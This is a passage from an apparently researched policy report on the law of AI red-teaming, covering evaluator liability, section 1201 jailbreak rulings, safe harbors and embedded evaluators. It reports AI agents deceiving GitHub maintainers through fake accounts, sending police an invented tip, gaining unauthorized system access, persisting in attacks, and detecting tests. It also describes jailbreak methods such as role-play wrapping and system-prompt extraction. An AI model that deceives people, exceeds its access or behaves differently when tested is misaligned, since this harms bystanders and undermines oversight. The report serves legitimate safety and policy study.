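The claim would probably fail for lack of compensable damage. The maintainer rejected the code, and English courts rarely award compensation in negligence for wasted time or other purely financial loss. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged users' equipment, AISI's admissions about its monitoring would have been important evidence against it.

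GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service, but a human is supposed to accept those terms on behalf of any automated account, and no human at AISI is known to have accepted them for the fake ones. GitHub could argue that AISI was responsible for the sign-ups, but it would then have to prove a recoverable loss, which X failed to do.

### Anthropic's share of the responsibility

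The developers could argue that Anthropic, which trained the model, supplied AISI with something dangerous. However, AISI is an expert body that chose to switch off the filters and connect the model to the internet. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that its production safeguards would have flagged the behavior immediately and that it had not previously seen this kind of deception aimed at real people. Both points weaken a negligence claim over the July test, but the second will not help Anthropic against claims over later tests.

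Anthropic looks more exposed over its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. People who don't know about a connection can hardly be reckless about what an agent does with it, so criminal liability is even less likely than for AISI. But failing to check the connection is typical carelessness, and the claimants would have had real intrusions to base their claims on.

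Probably nobody would be liable for the GitHub incident. The model is not a legal person, the evaluators lacked the knowledge that the crimes require, and the developers suffered little harm that a court would compensate. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warned in 2025 that autonomous AI could leave liability gaps of this kind. The lack of liability here is partly luck, because the same conduct by AISI would have led to a serious lawsuit if one maintainer had approved the code.

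### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

Three months after the AISI test, researchers deliberately directed AI agents at Anthropic's business systems. The agents belonged to Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents had reached the systems through third-party software.

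凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese article relaying The Washington Post's coverage, reports that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders who disclose security flaws. Its agents reached meeting records, salary and job-offer details, and internal Slack messages about advanced models. These accounts describe flaws in business software and mention no invented people, so the case is mainly relevant to questions of permission.

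The two companies disagree about the entry:

- Cathedral's draft report described a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defenses around some of America's most sensitive technology. Cathedral said that it had followed good research practice by keeping its access to data to an absolute minimum.
- Anthropic confirmed access to limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customer contact details and basic account records, but not to customers' conversations, code or model weights. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the program's rules and not accurately disclosing everything it had done.

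Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better. His opinion supports the value of the finding but does not settle whether Cathedral followed the rules.

Intent is easy to show here, since Cathedral meant to get in. The legal dispute would be about authorization. A bug bounty program gives permission in advance, so a researcher who stays within its terms has a strong defense under the CFAA, but may lose that defense for anything done outside them. Anthropic can consent to tests of its own systems but generally not to tests of its software suppliers' systems. Under the UK act, an honest belief that the program covered the suppliers' software would still matter, because the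 offenses require knowledge that access is unauthorized.

### Precautions

AISI gave its agents internet access partly so that they could download tools. The agents could have downloaded them through a connection that allowed approved downloads and blocked everything else, including new accounts and outgoing messages. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, then resumed most of its work around the start of October. Anthropic's misconfigured tests show that a team also needs to check that its tests are isolated, for example by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test before every run.

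A study of deception needs someone for the agent to deceive. Using simulated maintainers, played by software or consenting staff, avoids involving bystanders but can make the results less informative. In 89% of runs of the simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, so it may behave differently toward real people. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often, but they also suspected an alignment test more often. Making the simulation more convincing takes longer than connecting the agent to the internet, but it does not put strangers at risk.

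When a test needs contact with real services, a person should approve each account, message or code submission before it leaves the test. Anthropic's replays suggest that monitoring has to catch an attack early, because Mythos 5 seldom stopped once it had started one.

A team also needs to decide in advance who will inform outsiders and how quickly. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its August report and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and alert the users the agent had contacted. Bot Mutiny describes another case, in which a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". False information can do more damage the longer the recipient relies on it, so the team should send the first message before it finishes its internal investigation.

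For a deliberate test like Cathedral's, the main safeguard is a written scope that names the outside suppliers and specifies whether their software is included. If the scope doesn't mention suppliers, the team should stop at the first sign of a supplier's system and ask whether it is included. Complete logs of the agents' actions would also help resolve an accusation like Anthropic's that the researchers had not disclosed everything.

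## Attempts to write a research exemption into law

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office to let researchers bypass the safeguards on AI models to study bias. He sought an exemption from section 1201 of US copyright law, which bans the circumvention of technical locks on copyrighted works. The Office rejected the petition in October 2024, mainly because it doubted that the researchers were violating section 1201. Its reasoning is useful to people who test AI systems, but it doesn't affect the contract, hacking and fraud claims that researchers can face for using a false identity.

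### What the petitioners wanted

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 to discourage digital piracy. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is harming lawful uses of a class of works, or is likely to within the next three years.

Security researchers already had an exemption, but Weiss's supporters feared it did not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racial discrimination, since a biased answer may not count as a security flaw. The bug bounty company HackerOne, the policy firm OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, widened his request to "trustworthiness" research, which would include testing for discrimination, sexual imagery and other harmful outputs. A group of academic researchers joined them.

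According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section also sent letters stressing the value of such research. John Lynch, who had testified for the government in Sandvig, signed the department's letter.

The opponents were ACT (an association of app developers), a coalition of copyright owners, and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They argued that the exemption could cover any device containing AI, including disc players, and that nobody had identified a digital lock that researchers needed to break.

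### Why the Register said no

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, first narrowed the request to online generative AI services, because the supporters had given no examples of research hampered elsewhere. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she concluded that an exemption would not remove the obstacles the researchers had described, because those came from the operators' control of their own services.

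Two of the supporters' examples show why, since neither involved a threat under section 1201 or a researcher who held back because of it. In one, a team cut short its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts to get around its safeguards led to account suspensions. In the other, the image-generation company Midjourney banned Reid Southen after he reported that its software reproduced copyrighted images. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project, although Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

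Perlmutter also worried that an exemption could imply that similar research outside its terms was illegal. The Librarian adopted her recommendation. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, told reporters that the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*).

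### New accounts and misleading prompts

Perlmutter discussed the techniques one by one, and two of them matter most for user emulation.

The first is opening a new account after a ban, perhaps with a different credit card and phone number. A login system is a standard access control, so hacking past one could violate section 1201. But a banned researcher who registers again enters a valid password, and the login system works as designed. Most trial courts to consider the question have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. In a 2012 case about pirated television, one court wrote that "using deception to gain access to copyrighted material" was not what Congress had in mind. Perlmutter agreed that section 1201 does not prevent researchers from opening new accounts, but added in a footnote that she was not approving the practice.

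The second is the jailbreak prompt, a message worded to get an answer that the safeguards should prevent. In one study Perlmutter discussed, a chatbot refused to answer a question about malware until the researchers hid it inside a role-play. She reasoned that such a prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the software processes it like any other message. An almost unlimited variety of prompts will also get through, so a safeguard does not work like a lock that opens only with the right key. By the same reasoning, a tester who falsely tells a chatbot that a request is for a school presentation probably does not violate section 1201.

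The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, agreed with her about new accounts but not entirely about prompts. It thought that a jailbreak that extracted the system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions to the model, could be circumvention, so it supported an exemption. This narrow disagreement is relevant to researchers because reading the hidden instructions is one way to find out how a chatbot treats teenagers.

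NTIA (2024) had also urged the Office to state plainly when section 1201 doesn't cover a technique, since petitioners who lose usually don't learn whether they needed an exemption. Harley Geiger, who argued the Hacking Policy Council's case at the hearing, and Tanvi Chopra welcomed the result in a post for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. They wrote that researchers threatened under section 1201 over these techniques may now have grounds to call the threat bogus.

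That is a fair reading, but the recommendation does not bind judges, and Perlmutter repeatedly described the evidence before her as thin. Companies have also continued to argue for a broader reading of section 1201. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies under that section, alleging that they disguised automated searches as ordinary people's to get past Google's defenses. A court could therefore find that a team whose software agents pose as human visitors has done more than deceive.

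### What a granted exemption would not have changed

An exemption under section 1201 lifts only the ban on circumvention. By its terms, the existing exemption for security research is not a defense to liability under other laws, including the CFAA. At the 2024 hearing, a lawyer for the copyright owners said that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability."

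The gap is widest when someone opens a new account after a ban. The Register thought this was probably not circumvention, but under the Ninth Circuit's decision in Power Ventures, someone who returns after an operator has clearly revoked permission may violate the CFAA.

| Technique | Perlmutter's reason for thinking it was not circumvention | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| New account after a ban | The researcher uses valid credentials | Contract and the CFAA |
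| Waiting longer between requests after hitting a rate limit | The researcher is complying with the limit | Little |
| Rotating IP addresses | Blocking some addresses does not effectively control access if others still work | Contract; the CFAA if the operator has revoked permission |
| Jailbreak prompts | The system processes them like other prompts | Contract; other claims if they expose private data |
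| Fine-tuning (further training) that weakens safeguards | Safety training is probably not an access control, and harmless fine-tuning can weaken it too | Contract |

Fraud and identity-document law are just as separate, so a researcher charged over a false student discount or a forged identity card would not be helped by showing that the lie didn't bypass a technical lock.

Another problem was the supporters' own wording, which copied a condition from the security exemption that research on someone else's computer system must have the authorization of its owner or operator. Operators had not authorized the studies the supporters wanted to protect. NTIA proposed dropping the condition. Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about this, because earlier exemptions were for devices and works that people had lawfully acquired, and this one would have applied mainly to other companies' servers.

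An exemption could still matter when a technical lock, such as encryption, blocks access. Suppose a talking toy contains an encrypted AI model, and a researcher wants to decrypt it to see how it responds to children of different ages. Geiger and Chopra warn that section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for research that isn't about security. Even with an exemption, the researcher could not safely share the decryption tool with other teams. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains that the rulemaking cannot create exceptions to the separate ban on distributing such tools.

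### The rulemaking now under way

The Office opened the next three-year cycle in June 2026. Petitions were due on August 24, and on October 28 it published a proposed rule. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives the rest of the timetable:

- Supporters of new exemptions must submit their legal arguments and evidence by December 7, 2026.
- Opponents have until February 22, 2027.
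- Replies are due on March 22, 2027.

Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and will get a full review. The security research exemption should therefore continue. AI trustworthiness research has no existing exemption to renew, so its supporters needed to file a new petition by the August deadline.

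The Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions, along with the contested renewal, into ten classes. Its page for the proceeding names only Class 8, on bypassing software locks to repair devices, so researchers would have to read the proposed rule to see whether any class fits their work. If none does, their next chance to petition would normally come in 2029.

Supporters of any exemption for AI research would need better evidence than supporters offered in 2024. The most persuasive evidence would be a company's written threat under section 1201, or a planned study that a researcher abandoned because of the statute rather than account bans. They would need to include it in their December comments, because they cannot raise new evidence in their replies or at the hearings.

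The section 1201 process may be the wrong way to create a research exemption. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies", and NTIA agreed.

### The Knight Institute's proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University proposed a federal statute that would directly address false accounts. It would protect researchers and journalists who study social media platforms from lawsuits and prosecution, including contract and CFAA claims. The protected methods include automated collection, data that users donate, and accounts created for research.

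The protection applies only if the project aims to inform the public about a matter of public concern and the researcher takes reasonable steps to protect users' privacy and avoid misleading them. The work also must not materially burden the platform's operation.

These conditions distinguish deceiving an operator from deceiving its users. Mislove and Wilson's fictitious job seekers would probably meet them if the statute covered hiring sites, because the fake jobs carried warnings to real applicants. The Zurich experiment on Reddit would not meet them, because its purpose was to mislead users about who was arguing with them. New Mexico's decoy accounts would be a difficult case if a university ran them, because a decoy has to mislead the predators it attracts.

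The proposal predates ChatGPT and might not cover a chatbot that hosts no public posts. Extending it to chatbots would be fairly simple, and the condition about misleading users would be easy to meet because a private conversation usually has no other users to mislead. The protection for research accounts probably would not cover a forged identity card, and it would not stop an operator from closing the accounts.

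In 2021, a group of senators included a related protection in their draft Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but Congress has not passed the bill.

### Data access under European law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are services that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Chatbots are covered only if the Commission designates them. The article provides two routes:

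- Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A national regulator reviews the application and sends the request to the platform.
- A wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, can get access to data that is already public on the platform. They do not need the full vetting.

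The first route cannot help researchers maintain a false identity, because applicants have to say who they are and what they are studying, but it can sometimes make a false identity unnecessary. Under rules that took effect in October 2025, researchers can request data on recommendations and the results of a company's own experiments. A platform's internal test of what it shows 14-year-olds could be more informative than a study using twenty fake teenage accounts.

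But the researcher then has to trust the operator's data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its US users. Researchers can use a few sock puppet accounts to check whether the operator's numbers match what users see, though the accounts could not replace a dataset of that size.

The second route also concerns data that researchers gather without the platform's help. A recital to the act says that providers should not prevent eligible researchers from using publicly accessible data to study systemic risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping its public data. X had based its contract claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate on the same ban.

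This route is much less useful to a researcher with a false identity. A feed that a platform assembles for a supposed 14-year-old is visible only to that account, so, unlike public posts, it is hard to call publicly accessible. Article 40 also does not mention invented accounts or excuse a false statement at sign-up.

### State AI laws

American states have passed laws on frontier AI without protecting outsiders who test it. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten measures in seven states, including those enacted in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research, and none creates a new offense for researchers. The measures require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

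A researcher posing as a teenager is therefore in the same legal position as before these laws passed. But the laws may indirectly make matters worse, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse requests that resemble hacking, even when the user has permission to test the system. The review acknowledges that this is an inference and that such refusals began before the laws. After an OpenAI test agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators, who had to switch to an open model.

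Connecticut's law is the most helpful. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond what the owner granted, so an authorized test does not count as a cyberattack. But this gives little protection to a researcher who hides from the operator, because the operator has not knowingly authorized the test.

In draft guidance, the federal standards agency NIST suggests giving verified organizations earlier access to risky capabilities. Verification suits someone who wants to use a model as a security tool, but it defeats the purpose of user emulation, in which the operator must not know that the account belongs to a researcher. A law that protects only verified researchers would leave out many of the studies that need a false persona, unless the researcher could register with a regulator and stay anonymous to the operator.

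The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would block certain state obligations on AI developers. According to the same review, it also has no provision for security research.

### The case against exemptions

A good-faith exemption depends on a person's intent, which an operator can't see from the messages. NIST acknowledges in its draft guidance that security research and malicious use may look alike without more context. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards. A broad exemption might also make operators slower to close suspicious accounts.

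Lawmakers can reduce this risk by putting the burden of proof on the researcher. A real research team can easily produce a protocol written before the first prompt and a complete record of the conversations, which an attacker would find harder to invent after being caught. The exemption should also leave operators free to block an account while they investigate, as the Knight proposal appears to do. Britain's planned defense for vulnerability researchers would also include safeguards.

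Privacy is the strongest objection to protecting large-scale data collection. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, used a personality quiz to collect Facebook data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. People whose information ends up in a research dataset rarely find out, and they would find it harder to sue if the law protected the researcher. This objection has little force against the dieting test, where the only personal history is invented. A legislature could protect the use of invented personas in private conversations without protecting the mass collection of real people's posts.

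Operators would also bear costs. Perlmutter warned that heavy use of AI models on other companies' servers might be expensive enough to affect free or low-cost services. The expense depends heavily on the study's size. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 1,200 requests to ChatGPT's API would be a trivial expense for OpenAI, and API users pay for what they use. A team running hundreds of free accounts for months costs the operator more, and staff time is also spent if the operator investigates. An exemption could require researchers to pay the normal price and stay within other users' rate limits. A limit on the total number of accounts would be harder to set, because a study of rare failures may need thousands of conversations to find one.

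## Permission from AI companies and what it costs the research

Researchers have no statutory exemption to rely on, so they may want to ask the operator for permission. A few sentences of permission can remove most of the risk under contract and computer-access law. But researchers usually have to say who they are and what they plan to test, and the operator could then give them a better-behaved product than its ordinary users get.

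### Two safe harbors

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows published rules (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbor). Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had repeatedly banned, co-wrote the paper.

The team compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The terms for most of the popular systems prohibited common testing techniques such as jailbreaking. The team knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users justification for enforcing their policies, and the team found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

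Some developers had already promised not to sue security researchers, but the promises covered traditional flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, and not tests of whether a model would produce hate speech or abusive images. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so a company embarrassed by a study could decide that its promise didn't cover that study.

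Longpre and colleagues also described how researchers had adapted, though they acknowledge that their evidence came from informal conversations and not a representative sample. Some researchers chose milder topics or shared their findings only with close contacts. Much of the testing was on Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could download the model and run it without risking an account suspension. Testing a downloaded model is a sensible way to avoid legal risk, but it can't show what a teenager sees in ChatGPT.

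The team wanted both promises because either one alone leaves a gap. An operator that has agreed not to sue can still end a study by closing its accounts, as Facebook did to the New York University researchers. The technical promise is harder to keep, since the operator has to tell research from misuse. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to do this:

- Universities or other trusted organizations could approve researchers in advance, give them API keys and take responsibility for any misuse.
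- The operator could enforce its rules as usual but offer a transparent appeal and reinstate accounts that it had suspended over good-faith research.

For user emulation, an appeal is a much better option than a research key. A research key identifies its holder's organization with every request, and it gives access to the API, not the consumer app. Researchers appeal only after the operator has noticed their account, so the data they collected before then is unaffected.

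Any promise to leave researchers' accounts alone also creates a scientific problem, because suspensions and alerts are part of the product. If OpenAI exempts a ChatGPT account from moderation while a researcher uses it to pose as a 14-year-old, the researcher cannot find out whether moderation would have protected a real 14-year-old.

### Company policies since 2024

OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this covered. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warned that bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection"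 can deter testers if a company reads them broadly.

Companies' ordinary terms are also a problem for anyone with an invented identity. These were the main obstacles in the versions in force in 2025:

- OpenAI's terms required accurate registration information and prohibited bypassing its safety measures.
- Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking without its prior authorization, as well as using several accounts to get around its safeguards.
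- Google's policy on generative AI also banned getting around safety filters, but it allowed for exceptions on educational or scientific grounds.
- Facebook's terms allowed each person one account, under the name they use in everyday life.

Google's exception is the most useful to researchers, but Google decides when it applies. None of the four gave general permission for invented users, so the dieting test would require either a specific agreement or breaking the terms. Operators often revise their terms, so a team should save a copy of the version it accepted.

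### HackerOne's model policy

In January 2026 the bug bounty company HackerOne released a standard promise that AI companies can adopt. HackerOne (2026) said it builds on a 2022 statement for research on traditional software. According to CyberScoop, it also builds on the Justice Department's charging policy for security research, and the two definitions of good faith are very similar.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". This is broader than the Justice Department's definition, which covers only security flaws, and would probably include dangerous diet advice given to a researcher posing as a 14-year-old. Because the flaw only has to be potential, a study that finds the chatbot safe should also qualify. The statement also omits the department's requirement that the researcher act solely for the purpose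 of testing, which helps a doctoral student who also wants a publication.

The researcher must also design the research to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and the Zurich team would have had trouble showing that it did. The resulting information must serve mainly to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. A study of discrimination might not meet this second condition. If an employer's software ranks job applicants unfairly, the applicants may not count as its users, and a company could argue that fairness is separate from safety.

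A company that adopts the statement makes three promises:

1. It exempts the research "on a limited basis" from any terms of service or usage policies that would interfere with it.
2. It won't sue the researcher or report them, even for bypassing technical measures that protect the system.
3. If someone else takes legal action, it will, on request, take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

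The first promise would presumably cover a rule against false birth dates, but the statement doesn't mention false identities. Under the statement, researchers must ask before doing anything the policy does not address. Asking about fake teenage accounts may alert the company to the study, so it is better to ask a general question long before choosing a date or opening an account.

The promises cover research on systems the company owns or controls, and only if the researcher reports the research to the company while the program is active. A team should therefore report its results before the program closes, including results that show no problem. The statement sets no date after which the researcher may publish. Longpre and colleagues had suggested that researchers keep vulnerability details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

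HackerOne gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition, including withholding findings until someone pays for them, taking sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competitor. These exclusions would rarely apply to someone who poses as a customer and records the answers. More importantly, the statement contains no promise to keep accounts open. It is mainly a legal safe harbor, although a company would be acting inconsistently if it suspended an account for breaking a rule it had just waived.

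The statement protects nobody until a company adopts it. HackerOne's customers can use it alongside the older statement, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. By early December 2026, no public evidence had surfaced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta had adopted it. A researcher would have to check the particular operator's policy for the wording.

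### What a company cannot waive

A company can waive only its own right to sue, so the government can still prosecute and others can still sue. In 2019, for example, the sheriff of Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two security testers at the county's courthouse even though they carried a letter of authorization. The state's court administration had hired their company, Coalfire, to test security at several courthouses, including by trying to get in at night, but the sheriff did not accept that the state could permit a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

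Permission can still help against a prosecutor, because some crimes require acting without it. If an operator has declared a study authorized, the government will struggle to prove access without authorization under the CFAA. Wire fraud also becomes much harder to prove, because an operator that has agreed to invented users can hardly say that a false birth date mattered to its decision to open the account.

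Permission is much less useful for acts that are crimes whether or not the operator consents. An age-verification company cannot authorize someone to forge a driver's license, and no AI company can authorize a tester to generate sexual images of children. Longpre and colleagues recognized this limit and asked governments for guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbors for tests that may involve illegal content. Only a government can create a scheme like Britain's for designated testers.

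A more common complication is that one company's permission doesn't bind other companies. Suppose a start-up runs a companion chatbot for teenagers on a model rented from OpenAI. The start-up can allow a researcher to open fake accounts, but it can't waive OpenAI's usage policy. If the app has group chats, the start-up also can't waive the privacy rights of the teenagers in them. HackerOne states that its safe harbor does not bind third parties, and the dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic began with a test that went through third-party software.

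### Evaluators inside the companies

A few outside organizations have negotiated much more than permission to test. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study how AI models behave or work internally.

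These evaluators can all see how a model behaves without using a false identity, but each depends on the company for access, and the company has some control over what becomes public.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and conversations with staff | No veto; can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
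| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected internal evaluations | Can request redaction of non-public information; bars results about models used only inside the company |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that quotes the announcement. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

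METR published its first results under close access on November 5. Nobody could have learned them by posing as a customer, because they drew on eleven weeks at Anthropic, where METR's staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

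Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. It states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed evidence could help other developers move faster. That right to redact is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. METR had begun its work in August, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference.

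According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Researchers who use sock puppet accounts can criticize a company without risking their access, unless the operator finds the accounts.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI cannot use redactions to hide findings from its overseers.

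A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to an Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the program but thought Goodfire's part, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looked like contract work.

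Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

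These arrangements are a poor substitute for user emulation because they reveal different problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model misses dangers that arise while the company is training it or using it internally, which is a good reason to put evaluators inside companies. But testers who opened accounts found a fault that stops parental alerts from reaching parents, and an evaluator reading OpenAI's records of its teen safeguards could miss it. Companies also have only a few places for embedded evaluators and choose who gets them. A graduate student who wants to test a chatbot's answers about crash diets is unlikely to be given one.

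### Protection under the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. They also agree not to retaliate against them for testing or for publishing what they find, whether by legal means such as lawsuits or technical means such as suspensions.

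The conditions are that evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use findings as a threat, and that they follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is a more definite right to publish than HackerOne's statement offers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. An individual researcher probably could not enforce it in court, but could complain to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers.

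The protection is also a poor fit for someone posing as a teenager. It concerns systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, and advice about crash dieting would be hard to classify as one. Evaluators must also apply for the access under criteria that the developer publishes, so the developer knows who they are.

### When the operator recognizes the tester

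A test can badly mislead when the product can detect it. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the cheating by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them in ordinary conditions, which is similar to testing a chatbot through its app.

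Uber used a similar method against officials who posed as passengers. In 2017 The New York Times revealed Greyball, a program Uber had used in cities where regulators opposed the company. Employees looked for signs that a customer was an official, such as opening the app near a government office or paying with a card tied to a police credit union. The app then showed that person cars that did not exist. In Portland, Oregon, a city inspector who posed as a passenger in 2014 could not get a ride.

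Uber said the program was aimed at people who violated its terms of service. An operator can therefore excuse misleading an investigator by citing the rule the investigator broke. Uber identified the inspector's accounts without advance notice, so secrecy alone does not guarantee a fair test. An investigator with a new phone, an ordinary payment card and a home internet connection would have been harder to identify.

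AI companies sometimes test a different product from the one they release, even when they have no plan to deceive regulators. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 to a public leaderboard, where it ranked near the top. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it was not the one people could download. Meta had called it experimental, but readers of the ranking could easily miss that.

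None of these cases shows that an AI company has made a chatbot more careful for a known safety researcher. But an operator could easily do so by sending the researcher's account to a more cautious model, adding a hidden instruction or having an employee watch the conversations, and the researcher might never notice.

In 2020, Le Merrer and Trédan compared an online service that explains its decisions with a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for a prohibited reason and blames their shoes. A person who hears only one explanation cannot tell whether it is true, but comparing the explanations given to several people may reveal a contradiction. To make that comparison with an online service, a researcher needs several accounts that the operator cannot link, which many terms of service prohibit.

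### When the model suspects a test

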